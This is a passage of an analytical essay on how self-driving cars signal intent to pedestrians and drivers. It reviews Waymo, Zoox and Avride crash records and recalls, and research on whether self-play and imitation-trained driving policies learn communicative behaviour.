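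Waymo's more recent injury figures fit a similar account. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. Human drivers would have been in front in roughly half of those 169, or about 85. If Waymo's cars were in front in nearly all of their 88, people hit Waymos from behind about as often as they hit each other, and the reduction comes almost entirely from Waymos not hitting the cars ahead of them. Neither set of figures suggests that Waymos surprise the drivers behind them more than ordinary cars do, though people may leave more room behind a car covered in sensors, which could hide such an effect.

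Understanding AI reviewed Waymo's accounts of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 24 of those, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light, where drivers expect cars to stop. Another 13 involved a moving Waymo, four happened after the Waymo stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger, and one happened when a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic.

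The other six crashes happened while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. The legibility formula leaves out this risk from the driver behind. Six crashes in more than 100 million miles is few, but Waymo's whole published record includes only seven pedestrian-injury crashes. The yellow pedestrian symbol on Waymo's roof addresses this problem, and Waymo could check whether it lowers the number of these crashes.

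When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it in just over two minutes, but then an SUV swerved to avoid it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Palo Alto, a Waymo turning right stopped inside the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who rode into its side. The cyclist was crossing against a red light, but might have expected the car to keep moving out of the way.

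The freeway crash wouldn't count in Waymo's comparison, which leaves out freeways and any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. Waymo excludes crashes without contact because police records of human drivers also omit vehicles that nobody hit. This keeps the comparison fair, but it misses most of the harm a car can do by surprising other people into hitting each other. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and someone hits it from behind, Teoh and colleagues record a rear-end crash but not the pedestrian.

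### Zoox and unexpected braking

NHTSA opened an investigation of Zoox in May 2024 after two motorcyclists ran into the back of its cars and were injured. In one of the crashes, the motorcyclist came up quickly behind the Zoox and moved from the left side of the lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which helped cause the crash. Braking made the car less predictable, because the rider probably expected it to keep going.

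Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes the other situation, in which the software could brake harder than necessary when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near a crosswalk beside the car. The cyclist would see this braking as a clear offer to yield, but it would make no sense to a driver behind who had seen the light change and couldn't see the cyclist.

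Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025, four months after updating their software (NHTSA, 2025). NHTSA's investigators reviewed Zoox's hard-braking events as well as crashes, selecting the braking events partly by rate of deceleration. When they closed the case, they concluded that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions. All four involved vulnerable road users, a term that covers pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and three caused an injury. A regulator that collected such braking data from every company could measure unpredictable driving before anyone got hurt.

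### Avride and assertive driving

Too little caution also causes trouble. Avride runs automated cars in Dallas and Austin with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and some carry passengers who book through Uber. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA began investigating crashes involving these cars that it said "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". According to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents with automated machines, the cars changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, didn't slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles, and hit objects that stuck out into the lane.

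Early news reports counted 16 crashes involving Avride's cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the August recall notice, reports 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026. Only one involved an alleged injury, which was minor. According to The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm Is Being Investigated for Crashes*, Avride said that most of its cars were travelling slowly and that other road users had set off many of the incidents. The company says it has had fewer incidents per mile over time, but it hasn't published enough data to calculate a rate.

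The Avride recall covered 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. According to the notice, the cars might make "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". In the German simulators, a firm sideways move was the clearest signal a car could give to an oncoming driver. Avride's cars may have signaled their direction just as clearly, but a driver alongside can't use that signal if it comes too late to react. Trained operators who were watching for mistakes didn't prevent these crashes, so drivers in the next lane probably had little chance of avoiding them.

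Waymo also describes its newer driving style as assertive. The word is a poor description of what a company should aim for because it covers both taking a turn at a four-way stop, which follows a rule everyone nearby is relying on, and moving into an occupied lane, which breaks one.

### Three pedestrians

In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A light that turns on when the software plans to yield would most likely have stayed dark, and a person used to ordinary cars would see nothing alarming in a dark light. Early braking would not have warned her either, because it also begins with a decision to stop. The only signal that could have worked is one that stays on until the car decides to yield, such as the steady bar that meant "driving" in the Virginia trial, and a pedestrian would have had to learn its meaning first.

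On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She had no time to read a signal before she was hit, and no signal could have helped her once she was under the car. People expect drivers to pull over after a crash, so the car moved predictably, but it did terrible harm because the software had failed to detect where she was. Zipper thinks a human driver would probably not have moved the car.

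Understanding AI's reporters suspect that this case made Waymo's engineers more cautious about moving after a collision. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. A human driver would have heard him and moved the car.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact and that a human driver could not have slowed so quickly. At a firm 7 m/s², that much braking takes about 0.7 seconds, so a light that came on with the brakes would have given the child less than a second to notice it, understand it and step back.

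The car's speed mattered more than any signal could have. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car traveling at 15.9 mph that braked equally hard from the same spot would have stopped just short of the child (17² − 6² = 15.9²). The speed limit there was 25 mph, but Understanding AI reported that the collision happened 40 feet outside a school zone with a 15 mph limit. Teoh and colleagues describe it as inside a school zone. A slightly slower approach might well have prevented the collision without the child having to understand a signal.

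These records don't show what any of the three people saw or inferred. The company that runs the car writes the account in the crash report, which gives speeds, positions and injuries but not whether the child looked at the car or thought it would stop. Habibovic and Davidsson could report what European crash victims had seen and misjudged because investigators had looked into it. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating the Santa Monica collision and may do the same, but that would cover only one case.

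The low injury rate doesn't show how well people understand the cars. A car that always avoids hitting people will have a good record even if they constantly misread it, as the family in Brown's video did when they jumped back onto the sidewalk. Its record will also improve if pedestrians distrust it and wait for it to pass.

Crashes are also too rare to test displays. Suppose Waymo fitted a new display to half its fleet and the display halved pedestrian injuries. Researchers would need about 68 pedestrian-injury crashes to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At Waymo's current crash rate, that would take about 3.5 billion miles, or more than 17 years at its early 2026 mileage. Crossing times and near misses would give an answer within weeks, but companies don't have to publish that kind of data.

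### School buses and traffic officers

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and drivers must generally stop until it has finished. Children rely on this rule when they cross in front of the bus. Zipper reports that Waymo filed a voluntary recall in December 2025 because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses. Cummings suggested that a faulty software update might be the cause. Waymo didn't respond to that directly, but said that it tests every major update rigorously. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether a recall has fixed a problem.

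No display on the Waymo would have solved this, because the child trusts the signal on the bus and so has no reason to check each car. A convention that drivers nearly always obey can produce the same overtrust as the light at Leeds, especially in children, who are worse at checking. Any car that breaks the convention is dangerous, even if its braking is otherwise easy to read.

Waymo's recall of November 20, 2026, covers closed freeway lanes and intersections where a police officer or city worker directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California had already banned Waymo's cars from its freeways that month, partly because one had tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. Hogan argues that driving is "a social behavior", in which people wave each other through and improvise an order when the lights fail. He expects companies to work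 through such situations one recall at a time.

Almost all the research on displays is about whether people can understand the car, but an officer directing traffic at an intersection needs the car to understand the officer. When an officer holds up a hand to stop one line of traffic, pedestrians and other drivers start to move, and a car that ignores the gesture drives into their path. A display might help by confirming that the car has recognised the gesture, though human drivers confirm this simply by obeying it.

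Software that obeys gestures has to decide whose gestures count. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Anyone on the street could direct a car that followed every wave, but a car that ignored all gestures would also ignore a family at the curb trying to let it pass.

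## Whether trained driving policies learn to communicate

Engineers can write rules that make a car obey an officer's raised hand or brake early so that a pedestrian can see it is stopping. Research on driving software now relies mostly on training instead. A driving policy, usually a neural network, learns from recorded driving or from practice in simulated traffic. When a car with such a policy creeps forward at an intersection or drifts sideways before a gap, the movement may be a learned signal or just the quickest way through.

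### A test for communication

A behaviour is communicative if it changes what others do and the policy produces it because of that effect. Ordinary braking meets only the first condition. It makes pedestrians more willing to cross, but the car would also brake for a red light on an empty street. Researchers can test the second condition by checking whether the behaviour fades when others can't perceive it, as it should if it no longer gains the car anything.

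To test whether a driving policy learned a cue because it informs other road users, researchers have to hide the cue from them during training and keep everything else the same. If the policy behaves like one trained among road users who could see the cue, the cue wasn't for their benefit. Hiding the cue after training shows only whether others were using it. A network usually has no input that shows whether anyone can see its signal, so it will keep producing the signal, much as people use a turn signal on an empty road.

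The test is lenient, since bluffing passes it, and so does cutting in front of drivers to make them slow down. Sadigh and colleagues' planner would pass because its designers built it to choose moves for their effect on the driver, whereas a trained policy would have to learn to do this.

### What copying and practice can teach

In *imitation learning*, engineers train a network to make the actions that human drivers took in recorded situations as probable as possible. If those drivers edged forward to claim a turn, the policy will too. But it will keep doing so even if nobody responds, because it was trained only to match the recordings.

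A policy also can't copy what the recordings leave out. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) inferred each driver's acceleration and steering from the positions in Waymo's public driving data, so the inferred actions don't include headlight flashes or waves.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries actions, and training makes the ones that lead to reward more likely. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy drive the other vehicles, so the traffic improves along with the policy. This training can reinforce signals. If drifting left before a merge gets a car more room, drifting left becomes more common, and the copies learn to expect a merge when they see it.

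Self-play does not make copies of a driving policy settle on the meanings that people give to a car's movements. They could just as well learn that drifting toward the curb means the car will not stop. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out that self-play gives no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. Cars that meet only copies of themselves may also drive closer together than people would find comfortable.

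### Turn signals at a merge

In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) trained a driving policy through self-play and let it use a turn signal. He simulated a road, modelled on a satellite image, where some cars have to move from left to right and others from right to left. Ten times a second, the policy chose its steering, acceleration and whether to use its turn signal. It observed the positions, speeds and turn signals of the eight nearest cars.

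The policy earned 100 points for completing a merge and lost 500 for a collision. It also lost 0.1 for having the turn signal on, a penalty Tang included so that the policy wouldn't leave it on all the time. If that penalty applies at every step, the policy loses 3 points by signalling for three seconds. A crash also forfeits the 100 points for merging, so signalling is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a crash by at least about half a percentage point.

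In traffic made up entirely of cars following hand-written rules, those cars merged successfully 63% of the time, compared with 93% for the final trained policy. The trained policy also crashed in 6.0% of those trials, compared with 0.8% for the rule-based cars. Its success rate was 98% in a mix of rule-based and trained cars, so the increase from 63% to 98% reflects a change in traffic as well as in drivers.

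None of this isolates the effect of the turn signal, because self-play was also teaching the cars to brake, overtake and find gaps. Tang's evidence for signalling is qualitative. In one series of snapshots, a car turns on its signal, waits until the car beside it has accelerated away, and merges, but the other car might have accelerated anyway. The small penalty for signalling is some reason to think the signal was useful, since training should discourage signalling if it gained nothing. But a penalty this small could also have little effect on training when the other rewards are much larger.

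*Vehicle Communication Strategies for Simulated Highway Driving* (2018) shows how hard it is for a policy to invent a signal. Resnick, Kulikov and colleagues trained twelve simulated cars to reach their exits without crashing. In one version, the cars sent each other fixed messages with facts such as position, speed and whether they were braking hard. For cars that had seen some fog in training, these messages raised the success rate in fog from 70% to 86%.

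The team then let the cars fill the messages with any numbers, or choose which of the standard facts to send. The researchers expected the free-form messages to do better than the fixed ones, but they did no better, and training often ended with cars turning in one place for the whole episode. Resnick and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their training was generally unstable. Still, the difficulty makes sense, because a car gains nothing from sending a message until others can interpret it, and the others gain nothing from attending to messages that don't yet mean anything. Tang's policy may have avoided this problem because the rule-based cars around it already used turn signals normally.

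### Road rules that emerge in training

Driving conventions that need no message emerge more easily. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars only to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. Seven familiar behaviours emerged, including keeping to lanes and obeying traffic signals. Crowded roads and noisy perception were crucial to this result. Like the messages in fog, a shared convention helps most when cars can't see each other well.

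Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play at a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on a single eight-GPU machine, with up to 150 road users in each simulated world. One network controlled all of them, from trucks to pedestrians. The cars learned to take turns at merges, get through intersections without signals and clear occasional gridlock. The network beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any human driving data. In simulation, it drove an average of 17.5 years between incidents.

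Gigaflow meets one condition for learning to communicate, because its policy can't observe other road users' goals and has to infer them from motion, so a car could gain by making its goal obvious. But the policy sees only other road users' positions and speeds, not their acceleration, and it has no memory, so it can't tell a car that has just started braking from one holding the same speed. In the earlier crosswalk example, a car that had braked at 2 m/s² for a second would register only as a car going 8 m/s. The network might learn that slow cars tend to yield, but that is the assumption that misled Tian and colleagues' participants. Braking early and hard, which the legibility formula favours, would therefore tell this policy little about the car's intent.

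The benchmarks couldn't have detected signals to pedestrians either. On one benchmark, Gigaflow's policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. In four of them, a simulated pedestrian who didn't react to anything walked into the car, which had stopped or was swerving away.

### Stop signs and red lights in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for Tartu, Estonia, and hope to put it on a real car there. They trained two much smaller networks on a detailed map of the city and inspected the networks' mistakes by hand. On the main benchmark, their policies scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

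The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it didn't stop and caused a dangerous situation. The violations follow from the reward, which included no penalty for crossing a stop line because the map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the team didn't want cars to stop at every yield sign.

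The policy had thus learned only part of a stop sign's purpose. A full stop also helps people who are still deciding whether to cross, because a car that stops only when its software detects a reason to yield is harder for them to predict.

Of 110 red-light violations, about 84% probably came from a difference in how the two simulators define running a red light. In the other 16%, the car was avoiding a penalty. It lost points for crossing a line across the lane entering the intersection when the light was red, so it went around the line through the oncoming lane. A car rewarded simply for signalling could learn similar behavior, such as flashing a light at everyone.

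Sisask and colleagues also applied the after-training check described earlier to road markings. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither slowed. No collisions occurred, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of cases even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the cars were settling who went first by some other means, probably position and speed. The same check would work for a car's turn signal.

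### Pedestrians who can't react

At crosswalks in Tartu, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14%, passed in front in 15% and passed behind in 71%. Passing behind is efficient if the pedestrian is certain to keep walking, but a real person who sees a car heading for the spot they have just left might freeze or step back into its path.

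Cars could not have learned to signal to pedestrians in this set-up. The policy controls only steering and acceleration, not lamps or a horn. It could in principle signal through motion, but the simulator fixes the pedestrians' paths and timing in advance. Braking early to make a stop obvious delays the car and earns no reward, so training does not encourage it. No behaviour toward these pedestrians can be communicative under the test, because none of it can change what they do.

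Gigaflow's pedestrians reacted in training, but Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *SHRED* that the pedestrians moved with the same bicycle-like dynamics as the cars. A car trained with them is in effect practising with small, slow vehicles. The paper also reports that a script controlled the pedestrians in one of the realism tests.

SHRED, from Applied Intuition, trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, each with its own way of moving. Pedestrians earn rewards for behaviour such as keeping to sidewalks and crosswalks and walking at a plausible speed, and they can wait at the curb or jaywalk. A car loses twice as many points for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting another vehicle. Each type of road user has a network with memory, so in principle it can detect braking.

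On a planning benchmark with jaywalkers and construction zones, SHRED scored 67.5, while a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. Training with road users who react evidently works better, though the cars may have learned only to anticipate them rather than communicate with them. Chang and colleagues caution that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge from their rewards, and they did not test the policy on real roads.

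| Study | Car's means of signalling besides motion | Pedestrians in training |
|---|---|---|
| Resnick and colleagues | Messages to other cars | None |
| Tang | Turn signal | None |
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | None | React, but move like vehicles |
| Sisask and colleagues | None | Follow fixed paths |
| Chang and colleagues | None | Learn their own behaviour |

Even when pedestrians react to the car, its driving policy needs an incentive to inform them. A car that has decided to stop can move off sooner if the pedestrian crosses promptly, so a selfish policy might learn to make the stop obvious. Before that decision, the car gains more if the pedestrian waits, so the policy might learn to look as if it won't stop and brake only if someone steps out anyway. Tang warns that a policy trained among cars that always yield will exploit them by becoming "ultra aggressive".

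One remedy is to reward cars for how well others do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, combined the two interests using an angle φ:

reward = cos φ × the car's own reward + sin φ × the average reward of nearby cars

An angle sets how much each car weighs its own reward against its neighbours'. At 0° the car is selfish, at 90° it cares only about its neighbours, and at −90° it tries to harm them. At 30° it gives its own reward a weight of 0.87 and its neighbours' a weight of 0.5. In a roundabout test, the share of cars that succeeded was highest at an intermediate angle, so some concern for neighbours helped the group. The cars cooperated and competed through motion alone. Peng and colleagues simulated only vehicles, but if the neighbours included pedestrians, a car would have a reason to spare them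 a long wait at the curb.

### Keeping learned habits human

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried to stop self-play from drifting into private conventions. They trained an imitation policy on 30 minutes of human driving, then ran self-play with a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

penalty = sum over actions of τ(a) × log(τ(a) / π(a))

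Here τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the imitation policy and the self-play policy, respectively, take action a. The penalty is small when the self-play policy departs slightly from the imitation policy, and large when it rarely does what a person would probably do. Suppose the imitation policy would brake with probability 0.8 and hold its speed with probability 0.2. A self-play policy that brakes with probability 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.03, and one that brakes with probability 0.1 incurs a penalty of 1.36.

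The researchers then replaced the other cars with replays of recorded human drivers. Without the penalty, the share of cars that collided rose from 4% among copies to 24% among the replayed humans. With the penalty, it rose from 3% to 10%. The cars with the penalty kept more distance and drove more like the recorded drivers.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. The policy trained by self-play alone caused collisions in 2.1% of encounters with replayed human drivers. Adding 30 minutes of human data cut this to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for an imitation policy trained on 52 days of human driving. However, the self-play policy left the road slightly more often with the human data (1.4%) than without it (0.6%). In one example, the policy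 trained without human data squeezes through a narrow gap, while the policy trained with human data waits for the other cars to pass.

These tests measure how well a car fits in with people, but not whether people understand the car. A replayed driver follows the recording whatever the car does, so the car's signals have no effect, and a car whose intentions people couldn't interpret could still score well. The team also tested the cars against rule-based drivers who do react, but only by keeping a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, so they would not respond to a subtle drift within the lane.

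The human data could still help with signalling in a way these experiments did not measure. If a policy learned through self-play to signal by drifting sideways, the penalty would favour the direction that human drivers use. It would also discourage the car from braking more firmly than people do, even though firmer braking might be a clearer signal.

Some teams use far more human data. *SPACeR* (2025) replaces the small imitation policy with a large model of human driving, because policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. Chang and colleagues report that SHRED, which uses no human data, scores slightly higher than SPACeR on a measure of realism (0.721 against 0.717). But that measure compares simulated motion with recorded motion, so a car could score well even if nobody understood it.

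Anchoring a policy to human driving also raises the question of which humans to imitate. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) adapted an imitation policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left. They trained it through self-play on Singapore's map, using facts such as local speed limits and traffic density, and penalized departures from the Boston policy. The success rate rose from 42% to over 90%. But a map doesn't show whether local drivers treat a small nudge as a request or an insult. Lee and colleagues saw pedestrians walk out without stopping far more often in Leeds and Athens than in Munich, so a car may need local data to learn suitable driving habits even where it can follow a route without them.

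### Intent copied from human left turns

In *Human-Like Implicit Intention Expression for Autonomous Driving Motion Planning*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2023) looked for signals in human driving and built a planner to reproduce them. They used drone video of an intersection in Tianjin, China, and selected 268 encounters between a car turning left and an oncoming car going straight. Left-turning drivers who went first usually began steering early and drifted sideways before the stop line. Those who yielded drove straight some way into the intersection before turning.

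Their planner receives a decision to go or yield from other software, then generates possible paths that stay within the range human drivers use for that decision. It picks among them using a reward for speed, comfort and safety, which the team learned from the recorded drivers with inverse reinforcement learning. No part of the reward measures whether the other driver understands, so the signal comes entirely from restricting the paths.

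Fourteen licensed drivers then met left-turning cars in 20 driving-simulator scenarios each. The new planner controlled the car in some scenarios, and a similar planner without the restriction controlled it in others. The drivers rated the clarity of the car's intent under the new planner at 4.23 out of 5 on average, with a median of 5, compared with a median of 3 for the other planner. They also said they understood the intent earlier with the new planner. Its ratings were lowest, averaging 3.64, where neither car had a clear claim to go first, which is when a driver most needs a signal. In those scenarios, the difference between the planners could have been due to chance.

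This is the best evidence here that people can read intent in driving behavior that software learned from humans. As in the German bottleneck experiments, the clearest cue was a sideways shift. But by the test, the planner is copying a signal, and it would make the same early drift even if the oncoming driver were looking away. The drift is also a signal for drivers, and a pedestrian on the opposite curb sees it from another angle and has no reason to know what it means.

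### Language models and company software

Language models could avoid the problem of invented codes because they already produce words that people know. In Cohen and colleagues' robot videos, people understood text far better than body movement. If a language model chose the words on a car's display, people would have much less to learn.

The difficulty would shift from giving the message a meaning to making it accurate. The message would have to match what the planner is about to do, suit the pedestrian reading it, and appear before braking made it redundant. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications on vehicles that coordinate with one another, found that most of the evidence comes from simulation, benchmarks and offline tests. It also concludes that coordination through large AI models has no verifiable real-time safety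 guarantees in open traffic. Hu and colleagues see a role for language models in making intentions and plans easier to inspect, while conventional planning and verification control the car. For a display, this would mean that the language model chooses from a short list of approved messages, and only after the planner has committed to stopping.

To count as communicating under the test, a language model that picks sensible words would also have to learn from what pedestrians did after reading them.

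Companies are adopting self-play too. PlusAI (2026), which makes software for self-driving trucks, calls driving "a rolling negotiation with other drivers" and says that self-play lets its software practice the hardest moments millions of times. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate safety layer rejects any that fail collision checks before the truck commits to one. This is a sensible protection against bad learned habits, but a collision check doesn't reject paths that are safe but confusing. If the truck starts to drift toward a gap and the safety layer then rejects the merge, the driver alongside sees the truck abandon the move. At the German bottleneck, nearly every driver crashed when the automated car did that.

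PlusAI's description and Waymo's account of making its cars more assertive both give the aim of the software. Outsiders can't tell whether a particular creep or nudge is a learned signal without knowing how the car behaves when nobody can see it.

### An experiment that would show more

So far, trained cars have learned to coordinate with copies of themselves, to use a turn signal despite a penalty for using it, and to reproduce a human cue that other drivers find clear. None of these studies compared policies trained with an audience that could perceive the cue to policies trained without one.

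A simple test for turn signals would be to remove the neighbours' signals from what Tang's policy observes, retrain it and compare how often the cars signal and how often they merge. Computing power would hardly be an obstacle, since Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues ran 2,000 times as many simulated steps as Tang in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

SHRED is a better starting point than Gigaflow or the Tartu system for studying communication with pedestrians because its pedestrians learn to react. Researchers could give the cars a lamp, with a small penalty for lighting it, then train one population of pedestrians who can see the lamp and another who can't. To test whether cars learn to signal through motion, they could compare pedestrians with memory, who can tell when a car is slowing, with pedestrians who perceive only its current speed. The second group might step out at worse moments,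 and cars might brake early for them as a precaution. To avoid mistaking that precaution for signaling, the final measurement should use identical scenes in which the pedestrian is still at the curb.

A policy that has learned to communicate might brake harder at first than the lowest-cost stop in the crosswalk example, which began at 1.67 m/s² from 40 m. If cars trained among pedestrians who can see braking started at 2 m/s² or more, and cars trained among pedestrians who cannot see it started near 1.67 m/s², the difference would reflect the comfort that the first policy gives up to be understood.

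A signal that works among simulated pedestrians could still be one that only agents trained together understand. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest two ways to check how well cars work with unfamiliar partners. One is to pair them with agents from a separate training run, which have had no chance to learn the same habits. The other is to let people meet the cars in virtual reality, as Yang, Chang and colleagues later did with drivers at intersections. The participants should be on foot and should hear nothing about signals beforehand. If they start crossing sooner in front of yielding cars from the first group than from the second, and no more often in front of cars that don't yield, the policy will have learned a signal that people can understand without being taught.
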